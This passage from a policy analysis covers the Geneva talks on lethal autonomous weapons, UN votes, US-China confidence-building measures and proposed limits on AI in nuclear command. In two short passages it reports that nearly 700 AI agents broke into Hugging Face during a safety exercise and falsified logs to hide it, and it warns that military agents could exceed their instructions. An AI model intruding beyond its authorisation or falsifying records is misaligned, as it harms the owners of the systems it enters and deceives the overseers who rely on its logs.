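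The third claim is that countries abandon voluntary rules in war. Human Rights Watch (2021) argued that voluntary measures would open the way to widespread development and use of autonomous weapons. A government can drop a pledge overnight, while a treaty usually requires notice before withdrawal and often becomes part of national law and military training. Scharre and Lamberth found that legal status hardly affected past restraint, which counts against this argument.

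A treaty could still help by settling what the rule is. Austria warned in September that without legal clarity there would be "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". But a detailed non-binding text could also provide that clarity, so this is a stronger reason to negotiate precise rules than to insist that they be legally binding.

### Prohibit some weapons and regulate the rest

The ICRC would prohibit two categories of autonomous weapons, those whose effects people cannot adequately foresee or control and those designed or used to target human beings directly. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal under restrictions. Proposed restrictions usually limit the types of target and the area and duration of use, and require that a person be able to intervene. Stop Killer Robots supports a similar division.

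A treaty on this model first needs a definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft that governmental experts in Geneva were working with in December 2025, described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Because a system must be able to do all three, the definition excludes the Ukrainian drone whose pilot picks the target, even though software steers the final approach. But the word "can" seems to extend the definition to a weapon with an automatic mode that its crew rarely switches on.

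The Harpy is a loitering munition that hunts radars. It identifies, selects and engages targets, so the definition covers it. It does not target people directly, although the radar's crew may die. Whether it is too unpredictable depends largely on how its operator uses it. The operator can foresee fairly well what it will hit if it spends half an hour over open sea searching for a military radar with a distinctive signal. Over a city, for several hours, it may find a similar signal coming from a civilian site, or a military radar next to a hospital, and it cannot recognize that the site is civilian or weigh the danger to the hospital.

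Some invented numbers show why limits on area and time matter. Suppose that misleading signals appear at random, averaging one per 1,000 square kilometres per hour, and that the munition attacks every one it detects. The chance of at least one misleading signal is 1 − e^(−*m*), where *m* is the expected number. A search of 10 square kilometres for half an hour gives *m* = 0.005 and a chance of about 0.5 per cent. With the same weapon and software, a search of 200 square kilometres for five hours gives *m* = 1 and a chance of about 63 per cent. A regulator could permit the first search and forbid the second without reading any code, although outsiders would struggle to check afterwards which search the operator had ordered.

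If the owner gave the same airframe a camera and software for recognising soldiers, it would become an anti-personnel weapon and the treaty would ban it, though it might look no different from a distance.

An automatic air-defence gun on a warship is an easier case. It shoots at incoming missiles, which may arrive too fast for a sailor to approve each burst. The gun meets the definition, but it fires at objects, close to the ship, while a crew stands by to switch it off. The two-part design would allow it, probably with stricter supervision when friendly or civilian aircraft are near. The Patriot missile system's friendly-fire deaths in 2003 show why that supervision would matter. Navies that rely on the gun for survival would almost certainly refuse a complete ban on autonomous weapons, so allowing such defences removes one of the biggest obstacles to agreement.

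The weak point of the ICRC's proposal is the word "unpredictable", because predictability is a matter of degree and depends on the surroundings as much as on the machine. A ban on targeting people comes much closer to the clear line that successful limits have usually had, though negotiators would still have to decide whether it covers a truck full of soldiers. A treaty that banned only anti-personnel autonomous weapons and regulated unpredictability through testing and limits on use would provide less protection than the ICRC's proposal, but soldiers would find it easier to follow.

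### The Geneva talks from 2014 to September 2026

Governments first discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW in informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, where, despite the name, national delegations negotiate.

At the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, most governments wanted to open negotiations on new law. Human Rights Watch mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing this. An American proposal to spend two years considering a code of conduct won little support. The conference told the experts to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures" (United Nations, 2022), and gave them ten days of meetings in 2022.

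In November 2023, the parties agreed a stronger mandate, under which the experts would formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The last phrase let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text, because neither side had to concede whether it would become law. This was the group's first three-year mandate, and the parties asked it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, according to the Dutch government's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

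The group needed the full three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft that delegations revised repeatedly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from this text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). A year later the number had reached 76, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members.

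The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The following week, In den Bosch presented it to other diplomats. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an unofficial automatic transcript of that meeting. The agreed elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon system is, affirm that the law of war applies, and require human judgement and control to ensure compliance with it. They also list ways to reduce risk and deal with responsibility and accountability. The United States praised the definition and said that one had "long eluded" the group.

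States reached agreement only after cutting parts of the text. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia, the United States and other states insisted on removing references to design and development, to ethics, and to all international law beyond the law of war. The final text also omits earlier references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* adds that American and Russian delegates removed a requirement for a person to check AI-identified targets before a strike.

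These cuts especially hurt the two-part design. A ban on unpredictable weapons is hard to build on a text that does not mention predictability. The elements restrict systems that cannot comply with the law of war, but using such a system in a way that breaks the law is already illegal. Türkiye said at the experts' closing session, according to the United Nations transcript, that the references to control and judgement created no new legal standard and that the text should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

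The experts still gave future negotiators a useful, though narrow, starting point. After arguing for a decade about what they were discussing, governments now share a description of it, and Russia and the United States accepted in writing that human judgement and control are necessary.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts left the next step to the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty and finishing it within a year. The United States had suggested in early October that governments spend five years on a non-binding instrument.

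The conference stopped almost as soon as it began. Russia blocked the agenda by objecting to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*. Delegations moved into closed informal talks. They reached agreement only early on Saturday 21 November, after negotiating through the night.

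The result was a mandate for the experts covering 2027 and 2028. They are to "elaborate" an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 they are to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol to the CCW, according to Anews. The experts will again decide by consensus, so any party can block that recommendation too.

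Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument remained possible. Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". Both descriptions are fair. The experts' task has grown from possible measures in 2021 to elements of an instrument in 2023 and now to the instrument itself, but opponents of binding law can take back in 2028 anything they conceded.

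Journalists disagree about who prevented a stronger result. Africanews names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. The Guardian put more of the blame on Russia in a report relayed by Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* and by RBC-Ukraine. Diplomats told the newspaper that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegation looked for wording everyone could accept. The UN's draft report names no government, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026).

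These accounts are mostly consistent if we separate procedure from substance. Russia blocked the agenda, and its objections forced the chair to cancel several formal meetings, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported. Procedural disputes also prevented the parties from reviewing their compliance with the CCW's existing protocols. But both Russia and the United States opposed binding law. Russia's foreign ministry called restrictions premature, and the United States supported only a non-binding instrument. The American delegation may well have been more polite and more flexible about wording, but this did not bring it closer to accepting a treaty.

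The position of several American allies is harder to establish. The Guardian's report lists South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement, yet it also says that European and NATO states said they supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. Part of the confusion comes from the word "negotiate". France said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate an instrument. The European Union wanted an "ambitious negotiating mandate" but left the instrument's legal form open. A government can want negotiations without wanting them to produce binding law. Consensus also protects hesitant governments from scrutiny. Because Russia was certain to object, no other government had to show whether it would have used its own veto.

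### The votes in the General Assembly

Supporters of new rules have won votes in the UN General Assembly and its First Committee by large margins every year since 2023. No state has a veto in either body. All UN members discuss disarmament in the First Committee before resolutions go to the full Assembly.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | What the resolution sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Governments' views and a report from the Secretary-General |
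| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Informal consultations in New York |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Completion of the experts' text "with a view to future negotiation" |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiation of rules on autonomous weapons |

The 2023 count comes from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, the 2024 count from Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, and the 2025 count from the UN's record of the resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The Straits Times and Excélsior give identical figures for the committee's vote of 29 October 2026.

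Support barely changed as the resolutions became more demanding, which is a success for the treaty's supporters, but the opposition changed considerably. In 2023 the five votes against came from Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia, and the United States neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. In 2026 they came from the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. Four of those five have nuclear weapons. China abstained both times. It says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", which Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls a carefully cultivated ambiguity.

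Fewer governments also support a treaty than the 163 that voted for the resolution. A resolution does not bind the governments that vote for it, so they risk little by voting in favour. According to Anews, Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that spoke up for a treaty in Geneva three weeks after the vote. That is still more than enough to start negotiations elsewhere.

### Where to negotiate

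The CCW's great advantage is that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to it, so a protocol adopted there would have their consent, although each could still decline to ratify it. They belong partly because they can block whatever they dislike, but that veto makes the forum extremely slow. If the experts keep to their schedule, they will recommend a legal form 14 years after their first meeting. They had only 30 days of formal sessions between 2024 and 2026, and the parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks. The Guardian's report says that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. This overlooks a 2003 protocol on explosives left behind after wars, but that protocol deals mostly with clearing them up and did not ban a weapon.

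A treaty's supporters could try to use the CCW's own rules to start negotiations. Panama suggested in September that governments look at Article 8, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. The 70 parties that were ready to negotiate would be enough. But by the CCW's usual practice, the conference would need consensus to adopt a protocol, so a single party could still block it.

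The General Assembly could mandate negotiations by vote and open them to all 193 UN members. Egypt, whose delegation protested in Geneva about the exclusion of states outside the CCW, could then participate fully. The Assembly can also move fast. It voted in December 2016 to open negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and delegates adopted the text the following July. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, and there is little reason to expect Russia or the United States to join one on autonomous weapons. Whether or not they took part in the talks, they would not be bound without their consent.

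Willing governments could also hold a separate treaty conference outside the UN, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch says that governments can negotiate such treaties in 15 months. Since only supporters need to attend, they can agree on the strongest text and use the full two-part design. However, this route also starts with the weakest membership, and the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both earlier treaties. A new treaty's value would depend heavily on whether it changed how states outside it behave, as campaigners say the landmine treaty did.

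A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could also lose some supporters. South Africa wants negotiations to begin, but it warned in September against moving them elsewhere, because competing forums might deepen divisions. South Korea and Japan also want to keep the talks in the CCW. We therefore can't infer from an Assembly vote for new rules how many governments would vote to move the negotiations to New York.

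The best course for treaty supporters is probably to use the two years they have and prepare for a vote in the Assembly if the experts fail in 2028. They could take the agreed elements to the Assembly, including the definition that Russia and the United States have accepted. A credible plan to leave might also make opponents more flexible, since they would lose their veto over the text if the talks moved. Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive, and India has warned against parallel sets of rules. Both appear to care where the talks take place, but this is only weak evidence that either would make concessions to keep them in Geneva.

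### Absent powers and systems outside the treaty

Critics object that a treaty without the main military powers would restrain only the states that matter least. That objection is weaker when the danger is the spread of cheap autonomous weapons. The UN human rights office fears that armed groups and criminal organisations will acquire weapons that target people. A treaty could require its members to stop making, selling and transferring such weapons, which would reduce the supply even if the United States and Russia never joined. Supporters also argue that waiting for the great powers lets the governments with the most to lose from a rule decide whether it exists.

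The reply is much weaker for rivalry between great powers. An American planner who worries about Chinese drone swarms gains nothing from Austria's ratification. Some important producers outside the great powers, including Türkiye, are also unenthusiastic. A treaty might gradually change what American or Russian officers consider acceptable, but if neither country has joined, it gives neither much assurance about the other.

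A treaty on autonomous weapons would also miss most of the systems that matter for strategic stability. The experts' definition covers systems that identify, select and engage targets. It leaves out warning networks, programs that advise a president and software that tracks mobile missile launchers, because none of these engages targets. Even an automated system for nuclear retaliation might fall outside the definition if people had chosen its targets in advance. The CCW also deals with conventional weapons, so it would be an odd place to regulate nuclear command.

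The regulation of autonomous weapons and the prevention of nuclear war overlap a little. Lin's example of an AI that attacks satellites without human approval and accidentally blinds a rival's nuclear forces could well fall under rules on autonomous weapons. Requiring human control might slow such an attack enough for someone to ask what else the satellites do. Supporters can also fairly argue that preventing civilian deaths is reason enough to accept a treaty, even if it leaves nuclear war to other agreements.

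Advocates of binding law sometimes hope that the principle of human control will spread from one area of military AI to another. UN votes give them limited encouragement. In November 2025 the First Committee approved a general resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, with five abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control passed by only 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia opposed both resolutions.

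## The case for starting with confidence-building measures

The United States and Russia voted against both UN resolutions on military AI, but neither wants to start a war by accident. Advocates of confidence-building measures build on that shared interest by asking rivals to warn each other about accidents, explain how their AI systems are likely to behave, and agree on rules for when those systems encounter each other. A government can take these steps without giving up any weapons, so they require much less trust than a treaty.

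Horowitz, Scharre and Lauren Kahn, who often writes with Horowitz, have argued for this approach. Horowitz and Scharre set it out in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

Advocates also expect the measures to make later limits easier. Comparing definitions of human control would help officials draw a clear line, and comparing accidents may make them want limits more. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that red lines could enter the talks between Washington and Beijing only after gradual confidence-building had restored a minimum of trust. The political prediction that these measures would make limits easier is much less certain than the claim that two navies would benefit from knowing each other's rules.

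### Why an incident could get out of hand

A human captain given an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war" can judge when to hold a position and when to back off, and may ignore an instruction that no longer makes sense. CNAS argued that an autonomous craft would simply follow its programming. Its commanders cannot foresee every situation, so sending it into a crisis commits them in advance to actions they may not want. Drones have already been involved in tense incidents in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz.

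Part of this argument is out of date. In 2021, CNAS wrote that even the most advanced AI had no ability to understand broad guidance. Current language models often follow such guidance well, but they sometimes go beyond what their owners authorised. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents (AI programs that carry out many-step tasks by themselves) built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If agents like these broke into a foreign military network, its owner would have to work out whether a government had sent them.

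False information could cause similar trouble. According to War on the Rocks (2026), a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly started a war between the United States and China this spring, during the American operation against Iran. Even if that overstates how close they came, a quick way for the two governments to ask each other what they were doing would have been useful.

### A hotline for AI incidents

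An AI incident could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to the American and Chinese experts in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. One of them, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, proposes a dedicated military hotline. A government could use it to say that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

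Suppose an AI agent run by an American company breaks into a Chinese hospital's network and shuts it down. The company first has to notice and then tell the American government, which it may not want to do. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that both countries would therefore need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would also have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Triolo thinks they could do so when an agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm. That higher threshold would prevent many minor reports, but the early stages of an intrusion might go unreported. His colleague Melanie Sisson would want both countries' leaders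 to be told quickly about any incident that affected nuclear command.

The Chinese government would also have to believe the message. Suppose it thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. After a real accident, Washington would report one 90 per cent of the time. After a deliberate attack, it would falsely claim an accident 30 per cent of the time. When the message arrives, the probability that the attack was deliberate falls from 50 per cent to

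(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 25 per cent.

If Washington would lie 90 per cent of the time after an attack, the probability stays at 50 per cent and the message is worthless. A hotline therefore works better if the caller also provides information an attacker would want to keep secret, such as technical details that help the victim shut the agent down. But those details may expose the caller's own systems, and Triolo says the channel's durability would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

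A hotline also needs someone to answer it. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. Since a faster line would not fix this, both governments would have to authorise their duty officers in advance to share basic facts, even if only that an incident had occurred and that they were looking into it.

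### Encounters between uncrewed craft

Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of dangerous manoeuvres between their ships. The 1972 agreement required captains to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and avoid simulating attacks, and the two navies met regularly to discuss incidents. The new agreement would give armed forces a forum for sharing information about how they deploy systems that use machine learning. Horowitz thinks it could build on existing American-Chinese talks about maritime incidents.

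Two uncrewed vessels can end up in a confrontation even when the rules each one follows seem reasonable separately. In an invented example, an American vessel is programmed to follow any unidentified vessel at a distance of 400 metres to photograph it, while a Chinese vessel is programmed to treat anything that stays within 500 metres as a possible attempt to seize it. If the two met at night in the South China Sea, the American vessel would follow the Chinese one, which would then turn sharply towards it and call a patrol boat.

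Without an agreement, the two craft detect each other two nautical miles apart, each travelling at 15 knots. They will meet in four minutes, which may be too little time for an operator watching several other vessels to react. The American craft passes, turns and starts to follow. The Chinese craft swerves towards it, and they collide. Chinese officers see a foreign vessel that chased theirs and rammed it, while American officers see a Chinese vessel that turned into their own. The patrol boat arrives and seizes the damaged American craft. The two governments are now disputing a collision that neither ordered.

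Now suppose the two navies have agreed that their uncrewed craft will stay 1,000 metres apart and broadcast an identifying signal. The American craft picks up the signal and takes its photographs from farther away, so it doesn't trigger the 500-metre rule. If a fault brings it too close, the Chinese craft sends an agreed warning before it swerves, and both operators receive an alert. If the two still collide, duty officers know whom to call, and the navies can compare recordings at their next meeting. The agreement requires the navies to disclose a distance and a few signals, but no code.

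The rules would have to be more exact than those of 1972, which could rely on a captain's judgement. The other side could also exploit them. If the Chinese craft always gives way at 1,000 metres, an American captain could use this to push it out of an area. So navies would probably keep some of their machines' responses secret, including some that matter most in a crisis.

Markings would be a simpler first step. A distinctive light or radio signal would let a nearby crew know that a vessel had nobody aboard and might not answer a call, so they would be less likely to mistake a clumsy turn for a threat. But the signal would also give away the vessel's position, and a rival may feel freer to seize or ram a vessel when doing so would not hurt anyone. Markings are therefore much better suited to routine surface patrols than to submarines or to wartime, when both sides would switch them off.

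### Exchanges on testing and shared definitions

Armed forces may rush a new system into service because they fear a rival will do so first. CNAS called this a "race to the bottom" on safety. If two defence ministries explained how they test autonomous systems, each might worry less that the other was neglecting safety. They could say whether they test with jammed communications or in bad weather, and who has authority to stop a deployment, without revealing test results. Brookings suggests regular contact between technical experts in government agencies, which would not require the two sides to trade concessions.

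A government can describe good testing without carrying it out, and its description may go out of date with the next software update. Advice that makes a rival's weapons safer can also make them more effective, so governments will probably share general methods and withhold the useful details.

Shared definitions would require less from Washington and Beijing. Jiang wants them to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, because otherwise each could use the same phrase to justify a different degree of autonomy. One military might require an officer to approve every target, while the other might require approval only for the mission. The same problem affects the understanding on military AI that Bessent described after the Trump-Xi meeting in November. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the governments still have to decide which operations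 count as major and how much human participation is enough.

The two governments do not use the same name for the technology. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed in September to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but Chinese officials still say "artificial intelligence". The difference could matter in the South China Sea, where the uncrewed vessels would be running fairly ordinary navigation software that few people would call superintelligent. If the channel is for "SI incidents", officials should decide in advance whether a collision involving these vessels counts as one.

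### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Under the declaration, governments should use military AI in line with international law, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, and train the people who operate these systems. Each system should have a clearly defined purpose, and armed forces should test it throughout its life and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The declaration has no legal force and provides for no inspections.

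Horowitz counted sixty endorsing countries in spring 2026 and regards the declaration as a start on shared norms. It gives countries just beginning to buy military AI a reasonable checklist, and it gives allies a common vocabulary. But China and Russia did not endorse it in its first two years, so it did little for the relationships in which an accident would be most dangerous. The first version asked governments to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that passage when it revised the text in November 2023, before inviting other countries to endorse it.

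The declaration was still in place in 2026, but the United States may have lost interest in taking it further. Its vote in November 2025 against a general UN resolution on military AI suggests this, though a government can dislike a UN process and still support a declaration it wrote.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The first official US-China dialogue on AI, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

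Unofficial talks have gone further. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Centre for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Two participants, Sisson and Jiang, published proposals shortly before the Trump-Xi summit of September 2026. Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on the use of nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems autonomously, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. These red lines go beyond confidence-building because they set limits, but Jiang also proposed a hotline and a shared definition, which are confidence-building measures. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

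Both sides of this dialogue recognise that it is hard to know where to begin. Sisson has written that there is no accepted method for estimating how likely any kind of AI-powered military crisis is. Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, quotes this and replies that confidence-building will first have to overcome the security dilemma, in which one country's precautions look threatening to another. Xiao's point is somewhat circular, since the measures are meant to reduce such suspicion, but it does suggest starting with exchanges that reveal very little, such as emergency contacts.

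Official talks resumed in September 2026, when Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led a dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). At the summit that followed, according to the American account quoted by War on the Rocks, Trump and Xi agreed to establish a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", whose next exchange would take place by November. The Chinese account said that the countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

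The two countries were still setting up the channel on 10 November, when Bessent said in a speech that they "are establishing" it. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says he also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen nine days later, he called for closer communication and coordination on AI risks.

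It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report in Taiwan's United Daily News, said that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, the Chinese outlet Caixin still described it as due that month. The delegations may have met without announcing it, but there seems to be no public confirmation or published result, so nobody outside the two governments can yet credit the exchange with producing anything.

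Expectations were low. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic aim was to start a conversation about how each country saw the risks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's results might already be close to the most that relations between the countries would allow.

Economic officials lead the talks, which may cause further problems. A collision at sea or an intrusion into a nuclear network would need a quick response from the armed forces, and trade disputes could interrupt the talks. The current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and Washington tightened its restrictions on AI chips three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. A separate link between the two militaries would be safer, provided both sides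 kept it open when other relations soured.

### Delay, withdrawal and weak restraint

Campaigners for a treaty fear that governments will offer confidence-building measures as a substitute for law. They have some reason to fear this, since the United States proposed a code of conduct in Geneva in 2021 and a non-binding instrument in 2026. War on the Rocks also warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. But an American-Chinese agreement on uncrewed vessels would take up none of the CCW's time, and it would cover dangers that a treaty on autonomous weapons would mostly leave out. The objection is convincing when a government uses voluntary measures to block negotiations on the same weapons, but fairly weak otherwise.

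Governments can also abandon these measures easily. In 2023, after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing the military information required by the Vienna Document, a European agreement. War on the Rocks argues that a government departing from an established practice at least gives others some warning. That warning is a benefit, but a small one if war has already begun.

Treaties have a similar problem, because a party can withdraw or stay in and cheat. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that AI makes both more likely, since compliance is hard to verify and a party loses little by defecting. It therefore recommends talking to China without signing anything. Supporters of confidence-building can accept that advice for now, but the argument behind it weakens their hope of eventual limits, because years of friendly meetings would not by themselves make a secret program easier to detect.

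War on the Rocks lists rapid innovation, uncertainty about future military advantages, and AI's mix of civilian and military uses among the obstacles to a treaty. These features of AI also hamper voluntary confidence-building exchanges. A navy can tell a rival how a destroyer will behave and expect that to remain true for years, but a software update could change an uncrewed vessel's behaviour overnight. Private companies also hold much of the relevant knowledge, so a government may have nothing to report until a company tells it.

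Critics are largely right that confidence-building measures restrain nothing. War on the Rocks acknowledges that the proposed American-Chinese dialogue and channel would neither slow innovation nor change the balance of AI power, and that nobody would verify or enforce them. They could still prevent a war that started with a collision, a false alarm or a runaway cyberattack, because both governments would want to correct the mistake. They would help much less with software that tracks mobile missile launchers, because an honest explanation of what it can do might frighten the other side even more.

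China may be suspicious of the measures too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump should approach AI talks with China* reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. A hotline takes nothing away from China, so Beijing should find it easier to accept than a cap. Detailed exchanges about weapons are harder to accept, because a country that thinks it is behind may fear that openness will show its rival where it is weak.

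## The case for starting with nuclear uses of AI

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, although their governments were hardly talking about nuclear weapons at the time. Official talks had resumed briefly a year earlier and then stalled, as BusinessLIVE (2024) reported, and Washington had spent months trying to overcome China's reluctance. Those who would start with nuclear uses of AI find the agreement encouraging because it suggests that rivals who cannot agree on how many weapons each may have might still agree on a few things that machines must not do with them.

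Limits on nuclear uses of AI need few parties, since the United States, Russia and China could deal with most of the danger among themselves. These governments can also easily see the harm, because a mistaken launch would probably bring retaliation on their own cities. Most leaders already want to keep the decision to launch for themselves, though some autocrats who distrust their own officers may be an exception. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and no president has shown any wish to hand that power to software.

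A rule about AI also avoids China's main complaint about nuclear arms control. The Pentagon estimated in 2023 that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030, while the United States and Russia each deployed about 1,700. China therefore refuses three-way talks on reductions. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) described such talks as neither fair nor realistic at this stage. But a promise that a human will decide would restrict a country with 500 warheads no more than one with several thousand.

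Supporters propose three rules: a human would decide any use of nuclear weapons, no AI system would start an attack on nuclear command and control, and no uncrewed vehicle would carry nuclear weapons.

### A human decides any nuclear use

This rule forbids any system from launching a nuclear weapon, or issuing a valid order to launch one, unless a person has decided on that launch. The drafters would have to say when the person decides. Suppose a president enters a shelter during a crisis and switches on a machine that will fire if it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the shelter. She has decided, but she did so before any attack, and nobody will check whether the machine is right. A rule that says only "a human decides" might allow this, whereas requiring the decision to come after the alarm would prohibit it.

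The rule still permits a great deal. AI could detect missiles, recommend targets and transmit orders. A leader could give a submarine captain advance permission to fire, because the captain is human. Even Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership's death, would probably comply with the stricter wording, since by most accounts local commanders had to act before the missiles could launch.

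North Korea is the state most likely to refuse limits on nuclear uses of AI. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for a nuclear strike to be launched "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. The law may refer to standing orders for officers rather than a machine, but North Korea gains from leaving its enemies unsure. Any state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack has a similar reason to hesitate.

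### No AI system starts an attack on nuclear command and control

The danger here is that an attack on the other side's warning satellites, radars, command posts or communications could begin without any person choosing to start it. The rule would forbid AI from starting such an attack by any means, including a cyberattack, jamming or a missile. Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, the American and Chinese experts who published proposals before the September summit, both want some version of this rule.

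A ban on AI launching cyberattacks against nuclear networks without a human order would still let a general order such an attack and use AI to carry it out. It would also allow spying, although an intruder copying files from a nuclear network can look much like one preparing to disable it. Defensive software is a harder case. The Straits Times describes how one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might take that response for an attack and retaliate. A useful rule would have to cover automatic counterattacks, which armed forces may regard as self-defence.

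An autonomous weapon can obey a ban on attacking systems that carry nuclear orders only if it can identify them. Many satellites and networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and a government that told its rival which ones carry nuclear orders would be giving it a list of targets. Negotiators could avoid this problem by banning autonomous attacks on a broader class, such as all satellites that warn of missile launches or relay military communications. This would reveal less but restrict armed forces more.

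A government could also break the rule by accident. During a safety exercise, AI agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, and a military agent might exceed its instructions in the same way. The rule should therefore also require precautions, such as keeping agents that can carry out cyberattacks off networks from which they could reach a rival's command system.

Any power that plans to blind its opponent early in a conventional war might refuse such restrictions, and that could include all three powers whose participation is indispensable. President Trump has warned that broad restraints on AI could give China an advantage. An American or Chinese commander might accept a requirement for human approval of each attack on a warning satellite but reject it for thousands of fast exchanges in cyberspace.

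### No uncrewed vehicle carries nuclear weapons

The rule could exempt missiles, which also have no crew, by covering only craft that can leave base with a warhead before anyone has decided to use the warhead. It would then ban uncrewed bombers and submarines that patrol with nuclear weapons, but not ballistic missiles, which cannot be sent out before that decision. Russia's Poseidon would be illegal if it waited off an enemy's coast, but arguably legal if a submarine fired it like a torpedo, straight at a target.

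The rule would still allow uncrewed craft to hunt enemy submarines, refuel nuclear bombers or carry conventional weapons. It would not limit AI aboard crewed submarines, and it would not require agreement on how much human control is enough.

Russia would be the main obstacle, because it would have to give up Poseidon, its nuclear-armed underwater drone, or accept limits on its use. North Korea has also claimed since 2023 to have tested such a drone. The United States, which chose to give its new bomber a crew for nuclear missions, would lose little for now, though it might want to keep the option of flying those missions without a crew.

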